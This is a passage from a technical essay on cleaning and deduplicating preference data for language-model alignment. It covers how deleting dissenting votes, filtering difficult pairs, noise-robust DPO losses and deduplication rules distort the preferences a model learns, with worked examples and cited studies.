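With IPO, deleting the 30 dissenting comparisons increases the shift from 2 to 5. The model stays fairly close to its starting point, but a mild preference now shifts it as much as a unanimous one would.

IPO also ranks responses by their average win rate against the others in the data, so deleting pairs can change the order. Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C. If all three responses are equally common, and a response counts as winning half the time against itself, A's average is 53% and B's is 63%. IPO then favours B, although a majority prefers A to either rival. If a filter removes the comparisons with C, perhaps because they look too easy to be useful, A comes first. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves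 that no fixed way of sampling responses rules out such results in general, but that IPO keeps the right order if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

In practice, DPO's shift stays finite because training stops. For a single pair with a unanimous label, the gradient is proportional to 1 − σ(βh), which shrinks as the shift grows. Once βh is large, training ten times as long increases βh by only about 2.3. Stopping early is therefore a safeguard, but the size of the shift then depends on how long training runs instead of on people's preferences.

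Shared parameters also help. A network cannot adjust each pair separately, so similar pairs with opposite labels limit how far each can shift the model, as in the example with 1,000 prompts. This protection disappears if a filter has deleted the pairs with one of the labels. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues add that a separate reward model is less vulnerable than DPO, because developers regularise it and it never reaches the infinite scores that would fit the data best.

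Later versions of DPO limit the shift in other ways. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes two that penalise a model more heavily for relying on responses the data barely cover. These methods can limit how far training goes wrong, but they can't recover votes that a filter has deleted.

### Why people prefer different responses

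Deleting contradictions would do little harm if most of them were mistakes. Zhang and colleagues examined this in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs, each labeled by four annotators. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs diverged in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then sorted a sample of the diverging pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair.

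| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical detail | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
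| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Even the errors are not always annotators' mistakes, because two people may notice the same small factual slip in a response but disagree about how much it matters. The categories are also somewhat subjective. When three of the researchers independently classified the same pairs, their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa just under 0.6.

Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on these data, including one that learned from merged labels to predict scores on HelpSteer2's five-point scale. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them called a tie. When some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other, the average difference was 1.34, nearly as large as when they agreed on a winner.

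Keeping every annotation solved only part of the problem. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 79%, compared with 67% when trained on all the individual annotations. But the second model still couldn't identify the pairs on which annotators were divided, with a ROC AUC of 0.44, slightly worse than guessing.

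A single score per response isn't enough to make that distinction. If A and B have equal scores, people may find them about equally good, or half may strongly prefer A and half B. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a reward model predict a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response. The model treats the difference between the two rewards as normally distributed, with mean μ_A − μ_B. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, and one beyond 1.5 counts as a significant preference.

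For example, suppose the mean difference is zero. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will call a tie. If it is 3, the model predicts that only 13% will, while 31% will significantly prefer A and another 31% will significantly prefer B.

On MultiPref, this model was about as accurate as the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels (66.4% and 66.3%). It was better at finding divided pairs, with a ROC AUC of 0.62 compared with 0.46, which is useful but far from reliable. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such a model to find divided pairs, then removing them or treating them separately during tuning. They did not test whether this produces a better language model.

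### Thirteen filters on four datasets

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) contains the broadest test of preference cleaning. Its benchmark, PrefCleanBench, applies 13 methods to four datasets. Some methods use GPT-4o to score both responses, and some use reward models. Others are based on the prompt, or on how much the prompt helps a model predict the response. Five methods flip suspect labels, and the other eight remove examples.

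The researchers first trained Llama3-8B on the preferred responses and then tuned it with DPO. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the results. In the table, "removal by vote" means removing a pair if more than half of six public reward models score the rejected response higher than the preferred one.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Methods that lowered average reward | Reward without cleaning | Reward after removal by vote |
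|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | People | 5 of 13 | 6.00 | 7.29 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 7 of 13 | 6.32 | 8.48 |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 8 of 13 | 6.51 | 6.83 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 10 of 13 | 4.11 | 4.25 |

Across the four datasets, cleaning lowered the average reward in 30 of 52 cases, including 17 of 20 with flipping and 13 of 32 with removal. Removal by vote gave the highest average reward on every dataset and raised the reward in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training algorithm. With DPO and five different starting models, it raised the reward in 15 of 20 cases, and all five failures were on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2.

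Yeh and Li also report a win-tie rate, the share of prompts on which GPT-4o judged the cleaned model's response to be at least as good as the uncleaned model's. Because ties count, a rate above 50% doesn't show an improvement. If two equally good models tie on 30% of prompts, each has a win-tie rate of 65%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods had rates between 58% and 69%, including the 10 that lowered the average reward. The rates come from only 200 prompts, so their margin of error is nearly 7 points.

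One family of methods, which closely resembles the filter in the example with 1,000 prompts, trains eight reward models on the dataset itself and deletes the pairs with the smallest average gap in favour of the recorded winner. Deleting 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of UltraFeedback this way reduced the average reward from 4.11 to 3.99, 3.89, 3.84 and 3.73 respectively. On Anthropic-HH, deleting 30% raised it from 6.00 to 6.33. For methods that needed a percentage, the main results use whichever of the four settings performed best, so they somewhat overstate how well those methods work.

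Removing pairs by vote may work mainly because the vote finds bad prompts. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs flagged this way and found many greetings, vague questions, and requests such as writing product descriptions without any product data. Neither label is much use on such a pair, which helps explain why flipping the labels did so badly.

The gains may be smaller than they appear. Reward models vote on which pairs to remove and another reward model scores the result, so a bias they share could look like improvement. When Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two other reward models, removal by vote still usually ranked first. But on one of these models' scores, all 13 methods made the model trained on UltraFeedback worse.

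The results for a stricter voting rule are also strange. This rule removes a pair only if all six reward models contradict its label, so it removes a subset of the pairs that the majority rule removes. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it cut the average reward from 6.32 to 3.27, while the majority rule raised it to 8.48. The tables give no range over repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of this difference is due to chance.

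Automatic detectors also give very different estimates of how much data needs cleaning. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, software based on confident learning, on several preference datasets. It flagged 48% of the examples in SHP, 39% in Anthropic-HH and only 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, yet removal by vote helped most on PKU-SafeRLHF. A flag rate near 50% on two-way choices suggests that the detector's model can hardly predict the labels, which is only weak evidence that the labels are wrong.

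Pan and colleagues' own method trains a reward model while leaving out a set fraction of the data. It drops examples whose labels conflict with those of similar examples. In the example with 1,000 prompts, it would drop the 300 pairs in which the brief response won.

### Dropping the most difficult pairs

A filter can also remove pairs because they are difficult, rather than because they are mislabelled. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that some correctly labelled pairs are too difficult for a given model to learn from. Their method, Selective DPO, has four steps.

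1. Split the data in half at random and train a model on each half with DPO.
2. Compute the DPO loss on each pair with the model that did not train on it.
3. Repeat this with two more random splits and average the three losses for each pair.
4. Keep the pairs with the lowest average loss, and train on them from easiest to hardest.

Keeping half of UltraFeedback this way raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general prompts, by 9 to 16 points compared with ordinary DPO. Shuffling the easy pairs gave similar results, so nearly all of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs. The researchers chose the 50% cut-off partly based on earlier results on the same prompts, so the improvement may be a little smaller on other prompts.

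Gao and colleagues offer good evidence that a preference pair's difficulty is not random. The order in which models learned to rank 300 test pairs stayed much the same when the researchers changed the training data, the random seed or the model. To check whether the difficult pairs were mislabelled, they flipped the labels of the hardest 40% in another dataset, Argilla-dpo-mix-7k. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs.

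That rules out a set of mostly reversed labels, but not disagreement. If people are evenly split over a pair, the model can't learn anything reliable from either the recorded label or its opposite. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the loss is 0.36 for each win by a detailed response and 1.20 for each win by a brief one. Keeping only the half with the lowest loss would delete every win by a brief response, even if all 300 annotators had recorded their real preferences.

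The best evidence that some difficult pairs contain something learnable comes from larger models. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on growing shares of the Argilla data, starting with the easiest pairs. Performance peaked at 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model and at 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. If the extra 17% had been pure noise, it should not have helped the larger model. A team that moves to a larger model should therefore filter the full dataset again instead of reusing the deletions it made for a small one.

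### What these tests would miss

Win rates and average rewards measure whether a typical judge likes a model's typical answers, so they could rise even as the model became less robust for people with unusual tastes.

Suppose 70% of users want detailed answers and 30% want brief ones. A model writes detailed answers 80% of the time before filtering and 100% of the time afterwards. The share of users who get what they want rises from 62% to 70%, but among those who want brief answers, that share falls from 20% to zero. A judge that always favours detail would record an improvement from 80% to 100%.

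Real judges behave similarly. Zhang and colleagues found that a language-model judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed, about as often as in those on which they agreed (73.1%). When annotators disagreed over a pair in which one response complied and the other refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. If a filter deleted the comparisons in which people had preferred a refusal, such a judge would probably rate the model trained on the remaining data as an improvement.

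Yeh and Li acknowledge that automatic cleaning may remove minority views. They also point out that nobody knows which labels in these datasets are right, so their benchmark can't measure how many good pairs each method deletes.

A random-deletion control would help here too. PrefCleanBench trains for one pass over whatever data remain, so a filter that removes 30% of the pairs also removes 30% of the training steps. With DPO, shorter training itself guards against overshooting, so some of the gain could come from having fewer steps.

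The most informative test would use held-out pairs with many votes each. If 70% of people prefer one response, a reward model should give it a probability close to 70%, and the team can check whether filtering pushed that probability towards 100%. The team can also ask the language model for a brief answer and see whether it still gives a good one, because a model that writes at length by default does less harm if users can easily change that.

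### Correcting for noise instead of deleting

A team that expects some labels to be wrong can keep every pair and change the loss. The simplest version, conservative DPO, assumes that each label has a chance ε of being reversed. It mixes the ordinary loss on the recorded label with the loss on the opposite one:

L_cons = (1 − ε) · L(y_w, y_l) + ε · L(y_l, y_w)

Here L(y_w, y_l) is the DPO loss with y_w as the winner. The method is label smoothing for preference pairs. With ε = 0.1, the best gap for a unanimous pair is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, instead of infinite. But smoothing also shrinks the gaps that were right.

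Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead:

L_rob = [(1 − ε) · L(y_w, y_l) − ε · L(y_l, y_w)] / (1 − 2ε)

If random errors really do reverse a share ε of the labels, the average of this loss equals the ordinary loss on the correct labels. Suppose the DPO loss is C on the correct label and F on the reversed one. A correct label occurs with probability 1 − ε and contributes (1 − ε)C − εF. A reversed one occurs with probability ε and contributes (1 − ε)F − εC. In the weighted sum the F terms cancel and leave (1 − 2ε)C, and dividing by 1 − 2ε gives C.

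Robust DPO worked very well in an experiment that met its assumptions. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small language model to write positive film reviews, using pairs ranked by a sentiment classifier, and reversed 40% of the labels at random. On these noisy labels, robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels. Ordinary DPO reached 0.88 on the noisy labels, conservative DPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. The researchers knew the true error rate, and the classifier defined the right answer for each pair.

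The experiments on Anthropic-HH, where the true rate is unknown, used an ε of 0.1. Training Llama-2-7B with robust DPO improved its win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

Noise correction needs a lot of data. In theory, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO would with clean labels, where ε is the error rate. That is 1.6 times as many at a 10% error rate and 25 times at 40%. If a team could identify the mislabeled pairs perfectly, deleting them would require only 1.1 and 1.7 times as many. Deletion would then be much more efficient, but the available detectors fall well short of that accuracy.

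Robust DPO also assumes that ε measures mistakes. If the team counts a minority view as noise, the correction erases it. The loss treats an observed share p as a true share of (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε). The table applies each loss to the 70–30 split. Here Δ is the gap, which equals βh for DPO.

| Loss | Best gap with all 100 comparisons | Best gap after deleting the 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.85 | No limit |
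| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.66 | 2.2 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | 1.10 | No limit |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.3 | No limit | No limit |

With ε = 0.3, robust DPO trains the model as if everyone preferred A, just as a majority vote would. It also handles unanimous labels worse than ordinary DPO does. Chowdhury and colleagues show that it adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight of every pair. With ε = 0.1 that constant is 0.125, so training keeps widening the gap between the two responses at that strength even when it is already huge. Deleting contradictions first and then using robust DPO with the original error rate would therefore correct for the same problem twice and overshoot.

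Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let ε differ between pairs. They predict it from the length of the responses, how predictable the model finds the text, and how far apart the model scores the two responses. If p is the model's probability for the recorded choice, a pair's weight in training is

(1 − p) · (1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε]

Ordinary DPO weights each pair by 1 − p, so a recorded choice to which the model gives a 5% chance gets a weight of 0.95. Robust DPO with ε = 0.1 raises that weight to 1.08, and this method lowers it to 0.27. If ε reaches 0.5, the weight is zero, which has the same effect as deleting the pair, and above 0.5 the method trains towards the opposite label. This makes sense for distracted annotators, who probably do make more mistakes on long texts. But people also split evenly over long responses when their tastes differ, and the method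 treats that disagreement as noise too.

PrefCleanBench allows a rough comparison of deletion and correction on real data. On uncleaned data, robust DPO scored below ordinary DPO on all four datasets. On Anthropic-HH, for example, its average reward was 4.24, compared with 6.00 for ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO scored higher still after removal by vote. These results favour deletion by a good filter, though only on average reward, and a badly chosen ε may explain part of the gap. They also suggest that the contradictions in these datasets don't behave like random flips at a fixed rate.

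A team that corrects for noise should estimate the error rate, ε, from repeated judgements of clear pairs, where a changed answer is probably a slip. If annotators contradict themselves on 18% of these pairs, the formula from disagreement deconvolution gives an error rate of 10%. Correcting for these errors changes the 70–30 split to 75–25, which keeps most of the minority share.

When a pair's prompt is empty or impossible to answer, neither label is right, so an error rate doesn't apply. Little is lost by deleting the whole pair. There is more reason to keep vague prompts, because users will keep sending them. For these, it is often better to replace one of the responses with a request for clarification and ask people to compare the pair again than to delete the pair.

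## Removing duplicates from preference data and text

A team that merges several preference datasets will find many duplicate records. Removing the extra copies saves training time, makes a model less likely to memorise the repeated records and helps keep test items out of the training data. But a repeated record can be a second person's vote. Deleting it changes how strong a preference the model learns, even if every label was right.

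### Four kinds of duplicate

| What repeats | Example | What the repeat adds |
|---|---|---|
| A copied record | Two public datasets include the same vote by the same annotator | Nothing |
| A prompt with new responses | "Explain inflation" comes with responses A and B, then with C and D | A new comparison |
| A vote on the same pair | A second annotator also prefers A to B | Evidence of how many people share the preference |
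| Near-identical text | "Explain inflation" and "Please explain inflation" | Anything from nothing to a different question |

A copied record and an independent vote can look identical in the file. If two people prefer A to B, both rows contain the same prompt, winner and loser, and only an annotator code shows that they are separate judgements. Without that code, the team has to guess from the rows' origin. Identical rows in different public datasets are probably copies, because these datasets reuse one another's data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports a substantial overlap between two widely used collections, UltraFeedback and TuluDPO. If several people judged each pair in a dataset, identical rows within it are probably separate votes.

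Rules for removing near-identical text can treat different questions as duplicates. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, lowercases prompts and strips out punctuation and symbols before looking for exact duplicates. Questions about sorting a list in C, C++ and C# would then match if they were otherwise worded the same. It then groups prompts whose embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, have a similarity of at least 0.70, and keeps one prompt per group. A benchmark that needs varied prompts can lose a few this way without much harm, but in training data the lost prompts may be the only ones about C#.

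### How the matching rule changes a 70–30 split

Suppose 100 people compare responses A and B, 70 prefer A, and the file has one row per vote. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes gives A a score 0.85 higher than B's. The table shows what remains under different deduplication rules.

| Rule | Rows for A and B | Best-fitting gap |
|---|---|---|
| Remove only rows with the same annotator code | 70 and 30 | 0.85 |
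| Remove exact repeats of (prompt, chosen, rejected) | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| Keep the majority verdict for each pair | 1 and 0 | No limit |
| Keep one random row per prompt | 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | No limit, and in B's favour 30% of the time |
| Keep at most 25 copies of each identical row | 25 and 25 | 0 |
| Keep 25 of the prompt's rows at random | About 17 and 8 | Near 0.85 |

A reward model learns from many pairs, so random selection is less harmful than it looks here. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a detailed and a brief response, nine annotators vote on each pair, and each annotator has a 70% chance of preferring the detailed one. Suppose also that the model can tell the responses apart only by length.

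| What the team keeps | Wins for detailed and brief | Best-fitting gap | Implied share who prefer detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 9,000 votes | 6,300 and 2,700 | 0.85 | 70% |
| One random vote per pair | 700 and 300 | 0.85 | 70% |
| The majority verdict for each pair | 901 and 99 | 2.21 | 90% |
| One row for each direction | 1,000 and 960 | 0.04 | 51% |

Keeping one random vote per pair makes the estimate less precise, but it is still correct on average. Removing exact repeats almost erases the preference, because nearly every pair has at least one vote for each option and is left with exactly one for each.

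A team can remove the repeated rows without losing the split if it stores each pair once, with the number of votes n and the share p who preferred A. The loss for the pair is then

L = w(n) · [p · ℓ(A ≻ B) + (1 − p) · ℓ(B ≻ A)]

where ℓ(A ≻ B) is the usual loss with A as the winner and w(n) is the pair's weight. Setting w(n) = n has the same effect as keeping every row, w(n) = 1 makes all pairs count equally, and w(n) = min(n, 25) caps the popular ones. For this pair on its own, the best gap is 0.85 with any of these weights. The team can therefore decide how much a pair should matter without changing how divided people appear to be.

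### What developers do with repeated records

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from over 40 public sources to train a series of reward models. They treated two records as duplicates if the conversation, the chosen response and the rejected response all matched, and applied this rule across all the sources. If a pair of responses had votes in both directions, one record therefore remained for each direction, regardless of how many votes each had received. This probably does little harm to most of the collection, since many exact repeats across overlapping sources will be copies rather than separate votes.

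Later steps would often break the tie. If people had not originally labelled a pair, Liu and colleagues keep its record without relabelling only when the label matches their trained models' preferences. Two opposite records cannot both match the same model. A 70–30 split among automatic judges could therefore become a tie after deduplication and look unanimous after filtering. They acknowledge that their annotation procedure may not fully capture minority preferences. Their reward models led seven benchmarks at the time, but the experiments tested the human checks and the filters, not the deduplication rule.

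Matching on the prompt alone removes much more data. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) combines eight public datasets for training and removes repeated prompts. One of the eight contains 3,300 expert comparisons of answers to only 80 questions, so at most 80 comparisons could remain. Another ranks seven responses to each prompt, which gives 21 possible comparisons per prompt, and the rule would keep one of them.

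There is some evidence that extra comparisons for the same prompt add little. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) took 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each. They trained models with DPO on either one comparison per prompt, 180,000 comparisons of the same responses, or 383,000. The largest set included nearly all the possible comparisons, six per prompt. On average, it gave about the same performance as the smallest, with slightly lower scores on three tests. Adding new prompts did improve performance.

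However, GPT-4 had already rated the four responses in that experiment, and those ratings determine which response wins each of the six comparisons, so the extra comparisons were not independent judgments. The result is a good reason to spend money on new prompts rather than on more pairings of old responses, but it does not show that a second person's opinion of the same pair is worthless.

### When frequency is an artefact

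Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) reports that many first-time visitors type a greeting such as "hello". The site's researchers worried that these prompts would skew the leaderboard, so they limited the most common 0.1% of prompts, about 1,000 of them, to 25 occurrences each. This removed about 8.6% of the votes. In a collection of a million votes, those 1,000 prompts would have gone from about 11% of the votes to under 3%. If the site drops votes at random, the split of votes between models on each prompt stays the same on average.

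Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024. On a typical day, about 75% of prompts were clearly different from anything on an earlier day. Variations on "hi" made up 2.1% of the data. Other repeats came from visitors trying the same question on more models, or from popular test questions such as how many r's are in "strawberry". These became more common when a company released a new model.

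The strawberry question is mostly an artefact of data collection, because people go to the site to test models. Greetings are harder to classify, because they are weak evidence of which model is more capable, but people also greet chatbots in ordinary use. In other settings, repetition clearly reflects real use. If 400 users post the same abusive message, a filter that misses it makes 400 mistakes, and a dataset with one copy understates how much that error matters.

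When a team knows roughly what its users will send, it can reweight prompts to match expected use instead of deleting them. The weight for a kind of prompt is its share of expected use divided by its share of the data. If greetings make up 8% of the votes but only 2% of expected use, each greeting vote should count for 0.25 and every other vote for about 1.07.

Repeated votes by one visitor need different treatment from matching votes by different visitors. If one person chooses brief answers ten times, those votes are evidence of one person's taste, not ten people's. With anonymous visitor codes, a team can limit each person's total weight on a prompt without merging that person's votes with those of others who agree.

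On Chatbot Arena, a rule that removed votes only when the prompt and both models matched would probably delete few votes. With 100 models there are 4,950 possible pairings, so a repeated prompt will usually come with a new pairing, unless it is one of the most common greetings. The same rule would delete a much larger share of a dataset that deliberately collects several votes on each pair.

### What happened with web text

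Researchers have tested deduplication much more thoroughly on the web text used to pretrain language models than on preference data. FineWeb is a public collection of such text from 96 snapshots of the web. Its builders looked for near-identical pages with MinHash, a method that avoids comparing every pair of pages.

1. Break each page into overlapping sequences of five words.
2. Use 112 hash functions to turn the sequences into numbers, and record the smallest number from each function. For any one function, two pages have the same smallest number with probability s, the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either.
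3. Split the 112 numbers into 14 groups of eight. If all eight numbers match in any group, treat the pages as duplicates.
4. Put linked pages into one cluster and keep a random page from it. If page A matches B and B matches C, all three go into the same cluster, even if A and C do not match.

The chance that two pages match is

P(match) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which is 5% when s is 0.5, 77% when s is 0.75 and over 99.9% when s is 0.9.

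The builders first removed duplicates across all the snapshots, working from the newest to the oldest. This deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones and left 4 trillion tokens. A model trained on a sample of the remaining text did little better than one trained on text that still had duplicates.

To find out why, they trained two more models on text from a 2013 snapshot. One used the 10% that deduplication had kept, and the other used text from the 90% it had deleted, after they removed repeats within that part. The deleted text produced the better model. The kept text contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords, probably because good pages stay online for years and appear in later snapshots, so removing them from the old ones leaves mostly pages that soon disappeared.

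Deduplicating each snapshot separately worked much better. It left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on this data matched one trained on RefinedWeb, a strong rival dataset. The builders suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing huge clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing copies from clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

FineWeb2, a later collection in over 1,000 languages, restores some of the repetition. Its builders removed duplicates across all snapshots within each language but recorded how many copies each page had. Pages that appeared only once and pages with the most copies tended to fail quality filters more often than those in between. The builders therefore repeated pages up to ten times in the training data, depending on how often pages with the same number of copies passed the filters. This generally improved the models, even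 in languages where deduplication had helped little.

*Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also argues against one fixed rule. Passages that repeat only a few times may be quotations or updated versions of a page, so the number of copies to keep should depend on how often a passage repeats and how long it is.

These findings do not apply directly to preference data. The number of copies of a web page is an indirect sign of its quality, whereas the number of votes for a response is what a reward model is supposed to learn from. A rule designed for web text can also distort votes if it treats the two directions separately. For example, weighting each direction by the square root of its count would halve the reward gap learned from a 70–30 split, from 0.85 to 0.42. But the FineWeb experiments show that removing real duplicates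 can make a dataset worse by changing the mix of what remains.

### Leakage into test sets

The strongest reason to look for duplicates is that a model may have trained on its test items. If 9% of test pairs had leaked into the training data, and a model scored 95% on those and 70% on the others, its overall score would be about 72%. A comparison between cleaned and uncleaned data would also be unfair if cleaning had removed the leaked items from only one training set.

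Overlap of this size occurs in preference data. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) combines six collections, including two versions of UltraFeedback. Of 24,806 pairs set aside for the final evaluation, 2,245 had a prompt that also appeared in another part of the data. Only 121 shared a prompt with the training set. Most of the others shared one with the validation or test set. This overlap can still bias a final evaluation if researchers have used those sets to make choices. The study excluded all 2,245 pairs.

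A team can prevent this kind of leakage without deleting any votes by assigning each prompt, with all its responses and votes, to either training or testing. Near-identical prompts should also be kept together. If the test is a published benchmark, the team has to remove matching items from the training data instead. Liu and colleagues removed any record that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt, but about 23% of the records they flagged were false alarms.

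Even a test that changes every month can overlap with earlier data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines 197,217 conversations from Chatbot Arena and finds that removing exact and near duplicates would cut the number of prompts by about 20% on average. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Companies with access to one month's prompts could therefore prepare for some of the next month's.

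The researchers also trained a model with different amounts of Arena data and compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on 500 difficult prompts from the site. Its win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mix. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. The data therefore helped with Arena-style prompts in particular, but these results do not show how much of the gain came from repeated prompts, because the model could also have learned the subjects and style that Arena visitors prefer.

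### Memorisation and wasted training

Repeated text is easier for a model to memorise and reproduce, which is a problem if it contains private information. *Merlin* (2026) summarises earlier evidence from web text. Removing exact repeats of long passages cut word-for-word memorisation by a factor of about ten. Memorisation rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 to 100 copies adds about as much as going from 1 to 10. Removing only exact copies leaves much of the risk, because near-identical copies contribute about 80% as much to memorisation as exact ones.

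For preference data, the risk also depends on the training method. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, gave models the start of a training example and checked whether they produced a near-copy of the rest. To rule out lucky guesses, they counted an example as memorised only if a model that had not trained on it failed to do the same. Models rarely memorised data used only to train a separate reward model. They were more likely to memorise preference data when trained on it directly with IPO. Examples memorised during earlier fine-tuning mostly stayed memorised.

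Replacing 100 rows with one row with a weight of 100 would not solve this problem, because the text would have about the same total influence on training. Giving the row a lower weight and using the vote share as a soft label reduces that influence without changing the 70–30 split.

Repetition also uses up training that could go to new text. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which repeating a small part of the training data made models worse at predicting new text, although the damage did not rise steadily with the number of repeats. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) adds that more capable models learn nearly the same thing from two texts that have the same meaning but different wording. A team that moves to a larger model may therefore have more duplicates in practice than before.

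### Little direct evidence on preference data

Researchers have rarely measured what deduplication alone does to a model trained on preferences. Djuhera and colleagues came close when they combined five preference datasets, removed duplicates, and kept only pairs that passed several quality tests. The resulting dataset was 37% smaller than TuluDPO and gave slightly better average scores on 14 benchmarks (54.2% compared with 54.0% for a Llama model, and 60.5% compared with 59.6% for a Qwen model). But the team changed the sources, the quality filters and the duplicates together, so the gain could have come from any of them.

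A better experiment would use a dataset with several independent votes per pair, such as MultiPref, which has four, and would change only the matching rule. Removing exact repeats would turn both 3–1 and 2–2 splits into 1–1, and a unanimous 4–0 into 1–0. Researchers could train one reward model on the deduplicated votes, another on all the votes and a third on one random vote per pair, then compare each model's probabilities with the votes on held-out pairs.

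## What cleaning does to learned human values

Developers collect preference data partly to teach a model what people value and how much they value it. People often contradict themselves more when they care less about the outcome, so their contradictions can indicate how strong a preference is. Removing every contradiction may therefore teach the model the wrong priorities, even if all the annotators read carefully and answered honestly.

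### How wavering can reveal strength

Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer response A and 40% strongly prefer response B. The utility gap, meaning how much better a person finds one response than the other, is 0.5 for A's supporters and 3 for B's. Everyone answers with logistic noise, as in the Bradley–Terry model. A's supporters then choose A with probability σ(0.5), or 62%, and B's supporters choose it with probability σ(−3), or 5%. The share of all answers that favour A is

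0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.39

B therefore wins the pooled comparison, although most people prefer A. B also has the higher average utility, by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9, but a reward model fitted to the pooled answers would learn a gap of only 0.44.

Now suppose the team asks everyone the same question many times and keeps each person's most common answer. With enough repeats, the team records everyone's favourite correctly, but the result reverses and A wins 60–40.

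| What the team does | Share of answers for A |
|---|---|
| Asks each person once | 39% |
| Asks 5 times and keeps the most common answer | 43% |
| Asks 25 times and keeps the most common answer | 54% |
| Records each person's true favourite | 60% |
| Asks twice and drops anyone who gives two different answers | 34% |

Dropping inconsistent people pushes the result the other way. About 47% of A's supporters contradict themselves, compared with 9% of B's, so the filter mostly removes people with mild preferences.

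Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much information about strength a team can recover from noisy answers. If one person answered each comparison many times, the noise would reveal that person's utilities completely, apart from an added constant. With a single answer from each of many people, it reveals them only partly. The researchers measure the loss as distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the trained model delivers, in the worst case. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and a person chooses between two responses with probability σ(β × gap), no method can guarantee a distortion below

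(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

| β | Chance of choosing the favourite when the gap is 1 | Best guaranteed distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 5.0 |

More consistent answers weaken the worst-case guarantee because they reveal less about how strongly people prefer one response to another. If people's answers are perfectly consistent, the guarantee also weakens as the number of responses to choose from grows.

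Ordinary RLHF and DPO do not reach the best guarantee. Their distortion is at least about twice as high when β is large, and it can grow exponentially with β when training has to keep the model close to its starting point. The best guarantee is reached by Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. These figures are for the least favourable populations, so the loss on an ordinary dataset may be much smaller.

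### When wavering misleads

The example assumes that people waver less when they care more, but they also waver more when a comparison is hard to make. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, a 2024 paper on difficult choices, people choosing between payments at different times contradicted themselves on about 5% of the easiest comparisons and about four times as often on the hardest. Some of that difference could arise because the options in hard comparisons are often close in value, as the paper notes. But an annotator might care a great deal which of two long medical answers is right and still be unable to tell.

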